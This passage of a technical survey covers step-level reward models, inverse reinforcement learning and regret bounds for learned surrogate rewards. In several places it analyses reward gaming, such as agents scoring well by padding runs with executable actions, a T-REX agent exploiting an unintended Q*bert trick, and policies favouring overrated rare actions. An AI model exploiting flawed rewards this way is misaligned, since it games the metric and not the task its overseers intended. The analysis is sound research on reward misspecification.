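The label for every prefix is the final verdict on the whole answer, and the loss is

−(1/T) · Σ_t [ l · log σ(v_t − m) + (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(v_t + m)) ].

The margin m, which Gao and colleagues set to 5, pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful answers further apart.

A prefix's label records whether one continuation of that prefix succeeded. A prefix from a successful answer may still contain a mistake that the model later corrected. Over many answers, these labels estimate the probability of success from each point, as the second term in RUDDER's loss does. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes other methods that don't need step labels, including FreePRM, which derives provisional labels from whether the final answer is correct.

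IPVRM computes each token's reward as the difference between successive values of V_t = t·v_t. This difference is β times the token's log-ratio, so the reward formula is the same as before and only the training has changed. The rewards add up to V_T, which is the answer's length times its final score and does not match the outcome.

A token's reward also differs from the change in the predicted chance of success. Suppose that after ten tokens V is 20, so the score is 20/10 = 2 and the sigmoid gives 0.88. If the next token adds 1, its reward is positive, but the score falls to 21/11 and the sigmoid to 0.87. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not changes in probability, and that the margin and the balanced training data keep the scores from being calibrated probabilities.

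ProcessBench tests the per-step rewards by having a model find the mistake in a worked solution. The table compares these results with the same reward models' average accuracy at choosing among finished answers. Q-RM is an earlier token-level model with an explicit reward output.

| Reward model | Finding mistakes (F1), Qwen3-0.6B | Choosing answers (%), Qwen3-0.6B | Finding mistakes (F1), Qwen3-8B | Choosing answers (%), Qwen3-8B |
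|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 25.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 27.8 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 27.1 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |

The 8B results support the critique. The three implicit models are almost equally good at choosing answers, but the two trained only on totals are worse at finding mistakes. But the gap is much smaller than for the 0.6B model, so a larger network may spread the total across steps more sensibly by itself. ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, which makes the test harder for a model that has learned to reward formatting.

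Even with IPVRM, the reward for a single token predicts the outcome poorly. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 candidate next tokens at random points in answers and let the model finish once from each. The correlation between the token's reward and the success of that completion was 0.02, partly because one completion is a very noisy measure and a single token rarely decides an answer. The accumulated prefix value did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

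### Progress scores for agents and chains of thought

An agent's run divides naturally into steps, since the environment responds to each action. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, apply return decomposition to these steps almost unchanged. They first train an agent to imitate expert runs, then let it attempt each training task ten times. On these attempts, they train a language model with a small additional network to output a contribution for each action given the history, using the usual squared-error loss to fit the sum of the contributions to the final reward. (*From Reasoning to Agentic* describes the method as scoring the agent's progress at each state and taking differences, but the network outputs the contributions directly.) The contributions therefore add up to roughly the final reward, at least for runs like the imitation-trained agent's.

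The agent's actual reward doesn't have this property, because Wang and colleagues add 0.5 for every action that the environment can execute. A successful run of eight executable actions then gets about 1 + 4 = 5, while a failed run of 20 gets about 10. Without discounting, an agent could score well by taking many executable actions, even if it fails the task. Wang and colleagues prove that their decomposition doesn't change the policy gradient, but the proof omits this bonus.

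*AgentRM* (2025) trains a language model to predict the value of each state rather than the contribution of each step. It explores possible runs with a tree search, estimates state values from their outcomes, and fits the model to these estimates by squared error. Squared error suits graded outcomes, such as the score in the simulated online shop WebShop for how closely a purchase matches the request. The values are not meant to add up to the outcome, since ten steps in states worth 0.8 would total 8. The differences between consecutive values would telescope when summed, as in RUDDER.

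Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use the implicit reward in a method called iStar. It differs from PRIME in three main ways. It adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in one action to get one reward per action, it trains on pairs of better and worse runs, and its reference model is the previous version of the policy. The pairs constrain only the difference between two totals, so the totals do not match the outcome. Each action's advantage is

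A = (advantage of the whole run) + α · (normalised reward of this action).

Here the reward for one action gets no contribution from later actions, so the size of that reward matters much more than in PRIME. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the gradient of the second term moves the policy towards the reward model π_θ, in the direction that most directly reduces the KL divergence between them (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). iStar therefore works like ordinary outcome-based training with a little preference training mixed into each update.

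*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, without training a separate predictor. It splits the text at line breaks and similar markers, then merges neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain. After each segment, it computes how likely the model would be to give the reference answer if the model stopped reasoning there, and how likely the model would be to write out a reference solution. A segment's reward is the sum of the changes in these two probabilities. The method computes these probabilities on existing text, so the model doesn't have to generate more.

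The raw rewards telescope to the overall change in the two probabilities and are then normalised. If normalising means dividing by their sum, the shares of the outcome add up to exactly 1, but they can be extreme. For example, raw rewards of 0.5 and −0.4 would become shares of 5 and −4.

The second probability is also a weak point. If the model predicts each token of a 200-token solution with probability 0.9, the whole solution has a probability below one in a billion, so this term would have little effect without rescaling. Ielanskyi and colleagues also warn that the estimate can become nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, because a good step towards one can make the reference solution less likely, though they argue that this is rare in mathematics.

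Two other methods avoid training a step-level reward model. *T2SPO* (2026) uses a frozen, general-purpose prediction model to estimate an agent's progress from earlier successful runs, and adds this estimate to the task reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores each step by the log-probability ratio between an agent trained with reinforcement learning and its reference model.

### Comparison with equal credit for every step

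A simpler alternative to step rewards is to give every token or action the same outcome advantage, as GRPO does. This needs no reward network, and its expected gradient is that of the true metric, apart from adjustments such as GRPO's scaling. Step rewards must therefore reduce noise or improve exploration enough to outweigh their errors. The table shows scores or success rates after training with the outcome alone and with step rewards.

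| Task and model | Step rewards | Outcome only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRIME | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-0.6B | Implicit reward with GRPO | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-0.6B | IPVRM with GRPO | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | IPVRM with GRPO | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | IPVRM with GRPO | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld), Llama-3.2-3B | SPA-RL without the 0.5 bonus | 73.9 | 77.6 |
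| Shopping (WebShop), Qwen2.5-7B | iStar | 77.4 | 86.5 |
| Box-pushing puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | iStar | 86.3 | 91.7 |

PRIME's clearest advantage was speed. It reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps. The table compares both runs after 240 steps. PRIME's average rose to 43.9 after 592 steps, but there is no outcome-only run of that length to show whether equal credit would eventually have caught up.

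The second row clearly shows step rewards doing harm. Yet in the same experiments, PRIME used the same kind of implicit reward and scored 15.2, which is better than the outcome reward alone. The difference may come from how the rewards enter the advantage. PRIME adds up all later rewards, so it matters little how reward is split between tokens. The GRPO version depends more on the split because its estimator can shrink later rewards. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

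IPVRM's gains also have more than one cause. Its best result on Qwen3-0.6B, 16.7, comes from a variant that also updates likely tokens that the policy did not choose. With this variant, the older implicit reward scored 14.7. Switching to IPVRM raised the score to 15.4, and balancing correct and wrong answers when updating the reward model raised it to 16.7. On Llama-3.2-1B, updating IPVRM without this balancing reduced its accuracy to near chance, and the resulting policy was worse than with a frozen reward model. Better training on prefixes therefore helps, but keeping the reward model stable seems to matter at least as much. The differences are small and seem to come from single training runs.

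The evidence for iStar is stronger on WebShop, where the gain of nine points is several times the variation between its three runs. Liu and colleagues also tested variants of the design, with one run each. Training on outcomes alone gave a success rate of 76.6%, token-level rewards gave 82.0%, and the full method, with one reward per action, gave 89.1%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome before computing advantages gave only 81.3%. On the box-pushing puzzles, the environment's own step rewards helped less than the learned ones (87.5% against 93.0%).

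In SOTOPIA, a test of social conversation where success can't be judged objectively, the gains were small. In difficult scenarios, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, which are relative gains of about 2% and 7%. Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

SPA-RL's results are harder to interpret. The PPO agent solved 99 of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks. Adding either the learned contributions or a simple hand-written bonus for executable actions alone raised this to 104, and adding both raised it to 106, so the contributions added only two tasks to the bonus's total. The contributions still contained some useful information, because random step rewards and an equal split of the final reward did no better than plain PPO. The gain over PPO was largest in runs of 25 to 29 steps, and SPA-RL did worse than PPO on tasks that took fewer than five steps.

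## Inverse reinforcement learning from high-scoring trajectories

A more indirect approach uses the metric only to select good trajectories, then fits a per-step reward under which those trajectories would be sensible behaviour. The metric can be anything that ranks single episodes, including a minimum or a pass/fail result, because the fit doesn't use its values.

The second step is inverse reinforcement learning, with the selected trajectories as the demonstrations. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives Ng and Russell's condition from the Bellman equation. In every state, the average value of the next state must be at least as high after the demonstrated action as after any other. Values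 are linear in the rewards, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities, usually with many solutions. One solution is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls the problem ill-posed. A practical method needs a further rule for choosing among the solutions.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

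Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose a reward by modelling the probability of whole trajectories. The method describes each step by a list of features f(s,a), such as speed or location, and adds them up along the trajectory to get f(τ). The model's average f(τ) must equal the average in the demonstrations. Many distributions satisfy this, and the method takes the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. In a deterministic environment, the solution is

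P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z = exp(G_θ(τ)) / Z,

where w is a list of weights, the reward is r_θ(s,a) = w·f(s,a), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory whose summed reward is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. In a random environment, the transition probabilities also enter the formula.

These weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the average f(τ) in the demonstrations minus the average f(τ) under the model, which suggests a simple procedure:

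1. Compute how an agent would behave under the current weights.
2. Compare its average features with those of the demonstrations.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the demonstrations and lower the others.
4. Repeat until the averages match.

The zero reward no longer fits every set of demonstrations, because it makes all trajectories equally likely. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted features with a neural network, because much of the earlier work relied on hand-selected features. The network makes r_θ more flexible, but the model still scores a trajectory by summing its per-step rewards.

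### Visiting two places exactly once

A small example shows the drawback of this assumption. At each of four time steps, a robot can be at place A, place B or home. The metric is 1 if the robot visits A exactly once and B exactly once, and 0 otherwise. All the demonstrations score 1, and each of the 12 possible orders appears equally often. The reward depends only on the robot's current place.

On average, the demonstrations spend one step at A, one at B and two at home. The maximum-entropy model matches these averages by choosing A and B with probability 1/4 each and home with probability 1/2, independently at each step. The corresponding reward for home is log 2 (about 0.69) higher than for A or B. The feature averages match exactly, but only 19% of the model's episodes (12 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2) visit A and B exactly once each, compared with 15% for a robot that chooses places uniformly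 at random.

A standard agent, which simply maximises the summed reward, does even worse. It stays at home for all four steps and always scores 0.

Changing the reward values doesn't help. If A has the highest reward, the robot goes to A at every step, and if all three places have the same reward, it has no reason to prefer any trajectory. More demonstrations don't help either, since these were already perfect. Making the reward depend on the step number too would work if every demonstration used the same order. With mixed orders, the state must record which places the robot has already visited, so that the reward can favour a first visit and penalise a repeat.

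### Letting a discriminator supply the reward

The procedure above must work out an agent's behaviour for every new set of weights, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) instead train the reward and the policy against each other. GAIL uses a *discriminator*, a network D(s,a) that estimates the probability that a step came from the agent rather than the expert. The agent's reward is −log D(s,a), so steps that look more like the expert's get a higher reward. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

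If the expert and the agent supply equal amounts of data, the best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / (d_π(s,a) + d_E(s,a)),

where d_π and d_E are the shares of time that the agent and the expert spend in state s taking action a. Suppose the expert spends 20% of its time on some state-action pair and the agent spends 5%. Then D is 0.2 and the reward is 1.61. If the agent increases its share to 20%, the reward falls to 0.69, and at 60% it is 0.29. This makes the discriminator a local surrogate, much like the refitted rewards in an earlier section. Once the agent matches the expert, every step has the same reward.

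Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body, and it generally did better than training a policy to copy the expert's actions. But GAIL matches only how often each state and action occurs. In the two-place task, a robot that chooses A, B and home with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 already matches the demonstrations in this respect. A discriminator that sees only the place can't distinguish the robot's behavior from the demonstrations, so training stops at a success rate of 19%.

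### Imitating the agent's own best episodes

When there is a metric but no expert, the agent can learn by imitating its own best episodes. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) introduces GASIL, which keeps the agent's highest-scoring episodes in a buffer and uses them as the expert data for GAIL. In the main experiments, the agent's reward is the environment's reward plus α times the discriminator's. Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) independently developed the same method in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*.

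Gangwani and colleagues tested the method on MuJoCo tasks in which the agent receives only the total score at the end of the episode. The buffer held ten trajectories, and the discriminator's reward had a weight of 0.8. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Task | PPO, score at the end | Self-imitation, score at the end | PPO, reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 252 | 2,996 | 3,401 |
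| Humanoid | 532 | 3,602 | 4,149 |
| HumanoidStandup | 44,000 | 181,000 | 100,000 |
| Hopper | 354 | 2,618 | 2,252 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 173 | 68 |
| Inverted pendulum | 344 | 8,668 | 8,694 |

Self-imitation recovered most of the performance that PPO lost without per-step rewards, and on three tasks it outperformed PPO trained with them. It worked equally well when the discriminator supplied the entire reward. Guo and colleagues found similar gains on tasks where rewards arrived only every 20 steps. They also found that the buffer must be a moderate size, because a buffer that is too small leaves little to learn from and one that is too large includes mediocre episodes.

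Return decomposition nevertheless did better on the same kind of task. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, IRCR, which gives every step its episode's score, learned faster than GASIL on every task. In tests by Ren and colleagues, randomized return decomposition learned faster than GASIL on most tasks. They attribute GASIL's slow learning to its need for fresh trajectories from the current policy, whereas their own agent learns from a replay buffer. The comparison therefore partly reflects the difference in learning algorithms. As in the other return-decomposition benchmarks, the hidden score was an exact sum of per-step rewards.

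Self-imitation can have an advantage when the metric isn't a sum. In game A from the earlier sections, the best trajectory is (0,0), but the least-squares fit to uniform data ranks (1,0) highest. Once the buffer contains only (0,0), the discriminator rewards action 0 at both steps, so the agent learns the best trajectory. In game B, where refitting can leave an agent stuck at (1,1), self-imitation can reach the better (0,0) if the agent fills its buffer with that trajectory before it settles on (1,1). This works because the best trajectory uses one fixed action at each step. If the good trajectories differ, as in the two-place task, matching their average behaviour may produce a trajectory unlike any of them.

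Selecting the best episodes also rewards luck. With the two lotteries from the section on rankings, the top episodes are all wins from the risky one, so the agent learns to choose it, although its rare losses outweigh its wins. The same would happen if the agent won the risky lottery only 1% of the time, as long as it played often enough to fill the buffer with wins. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this bias towards good outcomes removes any guarantee of improvement in random environments. They tested GASIL with noise in the robot's observations, and its lead over PPO grew, but such noise is different from a gamble with rare disasters.

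Gangwani and colleagues point out another weakness: the buffer can contain only what the agent has already found. In a maze with a nearby area worth 1 point per step and a distant one worth 10, eight separate self-imitating agents all got stuck in the nearby area. With an extra training term that made the agents behave differently from one another, some reached the distant area.

### Going beyond the demonstrations with T-REX

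Imitation limits an agent to roughly the level of its demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, which avoids this limit by learning from a ranking of imperfect demonstrations. T-REX fits a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss so that better demonstrations have higher total reward, then trains a new agent on that reward. For example, if three robots walk at speeds of 1, 2 and 3 and the ranking favours the faster ones, a reward that increases with speed explains the ranking and also favours a speed of 10.

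For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues took 12 playthroughs of each game from partly trained PPO agents and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and remaining lives in the screen images they gave the reward network. They trained GAIL on ten playthroughs from the agent that had produced the best demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
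| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

In 2019, T-REX beat the best demonstration's score in seven of the eight games and more than doubled it in four. But a high score doesn't always mean that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the reward tracked the true score poorly, and the agent succeeded through a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the reward favoured long games that the agent neither clearly won nor lost.

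T-REX tolerates some errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. With rankings from online workers, who agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, it still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight Atari games.

To get more training data, T-REX mostly compares short extracts from trajectories and labels the one from the better trajectory as better. These labels can be wrong when the metric is non-additive. For example, if success requires every step to go right, most extracts from a failed episode may contain no mistake, yet they are still labelled worse.

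Extrapolation can also go too far. Suppose the demonstrations for the two-place task show a robot that stays at home, one that visits only A, one that visits only B, and one that visits each once, ranked by how many places they visited. A reward for being at A or B reproduces this ranking perfectly. A robot trained with T-REX to maximise this reward would never return home, so it couldn't visit each place exactly once in four steps. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, since its robot never left home. Adding low-ranked trajectories with repeat visits would expose T-REX's problem, but no reward that depends only on the robot's current location could fix it.

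### Reusing an inferred reward

People often infer a reward to use it in a new setting, where copying the old actions would fail. Suppose a robot at a junction always turns left, and the left corridor leads to a charger. A reward of 1 for reaching the charger explains this, but so does a reward of 1 for turning left. If someone swaps the corridors, only a robot maximizing the first reward will still reach the charger.

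Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe exactly how much freedom remains when the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. Suppose we know the policy π perfectly. Then for any function V of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a]

explains the policy, and V is its value function, including a bonus for randomness. The demonstrations therefore leave one free number for every state. This is potential-based shaping, which is harmless while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. But the last term is an average over next states in the old environment. If the transitions change, this average no longer matches what happens after each action, and the reward can lead to the wrong behaviour. Cao and his co-authors prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up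 to a constant.

Skalse and colleagues find that a demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more about the reward than a perfectly optimal one, provided the assumed pattern is right. Mistakes in comparisons are also informative.

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, tries to learn a reward that survives a change of environment. Its discriminator has the form

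D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / (exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)),

where D is now the probability that a step came from the expert. The method splits f into a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), and keeps only g for later use. Under certain conditions, including deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant. In the junction example, g can't reward turning left because its input doesn't include the action.

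An inferred reward can also work poorly with a different learner. In the two-place task, the success rate was 19% with the random behaviour that the maximum-entropy model assumes, but 0% with an agent that fully maximised the inferred reward. A final GAIL discriminator is also a poor reward for training a new agent from scratch, because it was trained to distinguish the expert from an agent that already behaves almost identically.

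These identifiability results all assume that the demonstrator was maximising some per-step reward. If the metric that selected the trajectories isn't a sum of per-step rewards over the given states, there is no such reward to recover, and adding environments or discount factors won't produce one.

### Adding memory

Memory can help here, as it does with telescoped metrics. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) trains an agent to match the expert's whole distribution of returns rather than only the average, which matters if the expert is risk-averse. The paper proves that policies that depend only on the current state are not expressive enough to match this distribution. Its main methods add the total reward so far to the state. They assume the reward is known and don't try to infer a non-additive objective from behaviour.

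*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns the memory as a reward machine, a finite automaton that produces a reward at each transition. This version can also represent random rewards. For the two-place task, the machine would need five internal states: no visits yet, only A, only B, both, and a repeat visit. The algorithm infers the machine from recorded rewards, so a set of good trajectories alone would not be enough.

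### Expert runs for language-model agents

For language-model agents, the text so far already provides this memory. *From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) applies the adversarial approach to such agents with a method called StepAgent. For question-answering tasks, the researchers had GPT-4 produce the expert runs and kept only those whose final answer exactly matched the correct one. They used the metric to select trajectories, not to score individual steps.

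StepAgent cuts each expert run before every action and has the agent choose the next action. A discriminator learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's and supplies the reward for PPO. In the published loss, both terms average over the agent's policy, presumably a misprint, since the discriminator would otherwise never be trained on the expert's actions. A variant skips the discriminator and applies DPO to each pair of expert and agent actions. Neither version has to complete a run in the environment to get a reward, which saves a lot of time.

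The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. All the methods start from a model that has already learned to imitate the expert runs.

| Task | Imitation only | PPO on the final score | StepAgent, discriminator | StepAgent plus final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.6 | 63.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.5 | 55.0 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| ALFWorld | 67.8 | 67.9 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| HotpotQA | 33.0 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 38.9 |

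The step rewards clearly helped more than the final score, though StepAgent also kept using the expert runs during reinforcement learning, and PPO did not. StepAgent led ETO, an earlier method that learns from both failed and expert runs, by only 1.6 to 2.7 points on these tasks. Deng and colleagues also report an ablation in which StepAgent uses only the final score, but its figures are identical to ETO's on all seven tasks, so it probably was not a separate experiment.

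The agent always continues from an expert's history, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Deng and colleagues argue that StepAgent brings the agent's distribution of states and actions close to the expert's, but the training compares actions only in states that the expert reached. On WebShop, performance peaked after seven rounds of training with the discriminator and then declined. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent's actions had become too similar to the expert's to provide a useful contrast.

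## How errors in the learned reward become errors in the policy

An agent trained on a surrogate reward can lose out in two ways. The summed surrogate may undervalue the best policy, or it may overvalue the policy that the agent ends up with. Write J(π) for a policy's expected true score, E[R(τ)], and J_θ(π) for its expected summed surrogate, E[G_θ(τ)]. Let π* be the best policy under the metric and π̂ the policy with the highest J_θ. The *regret* of π̂ is the score it gives up compared with π*, and it splits into three parts:

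J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J_θ(π*)] + [J_θ(π*) − J_θ(π̂)] + [J_θ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ maximises J_θ. The other two are average errors, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*|R − G_θ| + E_π̂|R − G_θ|.

The regret is at most the sum of the mean absolute errors under the best policy and the chosen policy. If training stops before reaching the maximum of J_θ, the remaining gap in J_θ adds to the bound.

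In game A from the earlier sections, the least-squares fit to uniform data scores the best trajectory, (0,0), at 0.75 instead of 1 and (1,0) at 0.85 instead of 0.6. Both errors have magnitude 0.25, so the bound is 0.5. The actual regret is 0.4, because the surrogate scores (1,0) 0.1 higher than (0,0) and the bound does not account for that margin.

A designer can measure the second error by running the trained policy and comparing G_θ with the true score on new episodes. The first error is harder to check because the best policy is not available to run.

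### Why a low training error is not enough

Either error in the bound can be large when the average error on the training data is small, because neither is an average over that data. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the agent that collected the data took a certain action in one episode out of 10,000. Episodes with that action score 0, but the network predicts 1. All its other predictions are exact, and the best available score is 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.0001, but an agent that maximises the surrogate takes the rare action every time and scores 0, for a regret of 0.9. Testing the network on 1,000 new episodes from the same source would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the action.

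Making the action rarer shrinks the training error further but leaves the regret at 0.9, so no fixed training error above zero guarantees low regret for every source of data. A low enough error does guarantee low regret for a particular source if every trajectory has a probability of at least p > 0 in its data. If L is the mean squared error, the error on any one trajectory is then at most √(L/p), and the regret is at most 2√(L/p). With p = 0.0001, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires a mean squared error below 0.00000025.

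*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a bound that depends on the policy instead of on the rarest trajectory. The paper studies language models trained on a learned reward for whole answers, but the argument applies to any trajectory. The error in a policy's expected reward is at most C·√L, where C is the root mean square, over the data, of the ratio between a trajectory's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. In the example, C is 100 and √L is 0.01, so the bound is 1, which is exactly how much the surrogate overestimates the policy's reward. If the policy can produce trajectories that never occur in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

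Whole trajectories are hard to cover. If the recorded agent chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that covering single steps is enough when the metric is a sum of per-step rewards. Their coefficient, C_sa, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded agent does. In this example it is 2 if the state records only the step number. With n scored trajectories, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order H^(3/2)·√(C_sa/n), where H is the number of steps, apart from a term for the size of the set of candidate rewards.

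This result requires the true per-step reward to be among the candidates, which is impossible for a non-additive metric. For the ten-step success metric with random actions, C_sa is again 2, and the best additive approximation has a root mean squared error of only 0.03. But it predicts 0.011 instead of 1 for a perfect trajectory, so its error under the best policy is 0.99. Single-step coverage doesn't bound this error, because the error depends on a combination of steps. The whole-trajectory bound does apply, and its value of 0.995 is almost exact.

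Jia et al. point out that even when the metric is a true sum of per-step rewards, a reward that is fitted once and then frozen needs data that covers every policy the agent might choose. With *pessimism*, the learner values each policy using the least favourable reward that still fits the data, so different policies can get different rewards. If the data contains no episode with the rare action, a pessimistic learner assumes that the action may be worth 0 and takes the plan worth 0.9. This mostly removes the overvaluation of the chosen policy, so the data only needs to cover the best policy.

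### What a penalty for leaving the data changes

Language-model training often subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model from the reward. Tang, Chen and He note that this penalty appears in both the learned objective and the true one, so it cancels out of their difference and doesn't change the reward error for a given policy. The penalty helps only by keeping the agent away from policies with a large C.

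How well this works depends on β. Suppose the reference policy chooses plans worth 0.9 and 0.5 about half the time each, and the overrated action once in 10,000 episodes. The policy that maximises the penalised surrogate multiplies each probability by exp(G_θ/β) and rescales them to sum to one. With β = 0.1, it chooses the 0.9 plan 98% of the time and the overrated action 0.05% of the time, so it scores 0.89. With β = 0.01, it chooses the overrated action 81% of the time and scores about 0.17.

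A strong penalty can fail too if the network's outputs have no upper limit. If the network predicts 3 for the rare action instead of 1, the mean squared error is still only 0.0009, but with β = 0.1 the agent takes the action almost every time. The action's probability grows exponentially with the overestimate but shrinks only in proportion to its rarity. So for any fixed β and any training error above zero, a rare enough action with a large enough overestimate can dominate the policy. Clipping the summed surrogate to the metric's range prevents the most extreme cases.

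The penalty also suppresses rare actions that are good. If the rare action really were worth 1, the agent with β = 0.1 would still take it only 0.05% of the time.

Trainers estimate the KL divergence from the log-probability ratios of sampled answers, and often clip these ratios at a threshold ω to reduce noise. Tang, Chen and He show that a lower threshold reduces the sampling error but adds a bias that more data can't remove. Clipping also weakens the penalty where it matters most, when the log-ratio is large. An agent that always takes the rare action has a log-ratio of 9.2, so with β = 0.1 the penalty should be 0.92, but a threshold of 5 reduces it to 0.5.

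### Which way the errors point

Errors in G_θ have several causes, and many of them push in a predictable direction.

More data does not remove the interaction residual. When success requires every step, the best sum of per-step rewards undervalues complete success, as in the two-step success task. When one success is enough, the best sum overvalues a second success. For example, if each of two steps succeeds half the time, this sum assigns 1.25 to two successes, whose true value is 1.

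With too few labels, the surrogate overrates some policies and underrates others, and the optimiser then selects the overrated ones. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The policy with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 0.25 on average.

When every step has to succeed, old data in a replay buffer tends to make the surrogate overestimate the scores of near misses. Suppose an episode has two steps and scores 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise. Half the stored episodes come from an early policy that succeeds at each step 10% of the time, and half from the current policy, which succeeds 90% of the time. A least-squares fit to this buffer rewards a success 0.5 more than a failure, compared with 0.9 more for a fit to the current policy's episodes alone. For an episode with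 one success, whose true score is 0, the surrogate therefore predicts 0.41 instead of 0.09.

The variance penalty that Ren and colleagues use in randomized return decomposition shrinks the differences between steps, which matters if the agent subtracts a known action penalty from the learned reward. Suppose an action adds 0.5 to the score and has a penalty of 0.3. In a two-step task with independent steps, sampling one step at a time halves the action's estimated effect to 0.25, which is less than the action penalty, so the agent wrongly avoids the action.

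Fitting only to the best batches, as Qian and colleagues do, makes risky behaviour look better than it is. The risky lottery from the section on rankings has an average payoff of −1.1. If the learner plays it in 84 batches of 20 and keeps the best 64, the average payoff in the kept batches is about −0.5, because most of the discarded batches contain several disasters.

When episodes differ in length, a surrogate can reward an agent for taking longer. Suppose every successful episode scores 1, half of them take 10 steps and half take 100, and the network gives every step the same reward. The least-squares value is 0.011 per step, so a 10-step success totals 0.11 and a 100-step success totals 1.09. With negative scores the effect reverses, and the agent gains by ending the episode early.

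Jia and colleagues identify another error in process reward models that score a step by the expected return from that step onward. Adding up these scores counts the same reward several times. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while another gives 0 and then 0.8. The expected returns are 1 and 0 along the first path and 0.8 and 0.8 along the second, so the worse path has the higher total. Using advantages as the scores avoids this problem. If a policy takes each path half the time, the first step has an advantage of 0.1 on the better path and −0.1 on the worse one, and the second step has an advantage of 0 on both. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can be used as rewards without this error.

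### How many scored trajectories are needed

When the metric is a sum and the data covers the best policy's actions well, the rate of H⁴/ε² trajectories that Ren and Xie prove (see the first section) is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 16, whereas the known lower bound with a reward at every step grows by a factor of 8.

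The OPAC algorithm reaches this rate by being pessimistic. In each round it searches for a reward and a critic under which the current policy improves as little as possible on the recorded behaviour. It penalises rewards that don't add up to roughly the observed scores, and critics that are inconsistent with the rewards. The policy then shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highest. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the candidate rewards and that the critic can represent the values it must learn.

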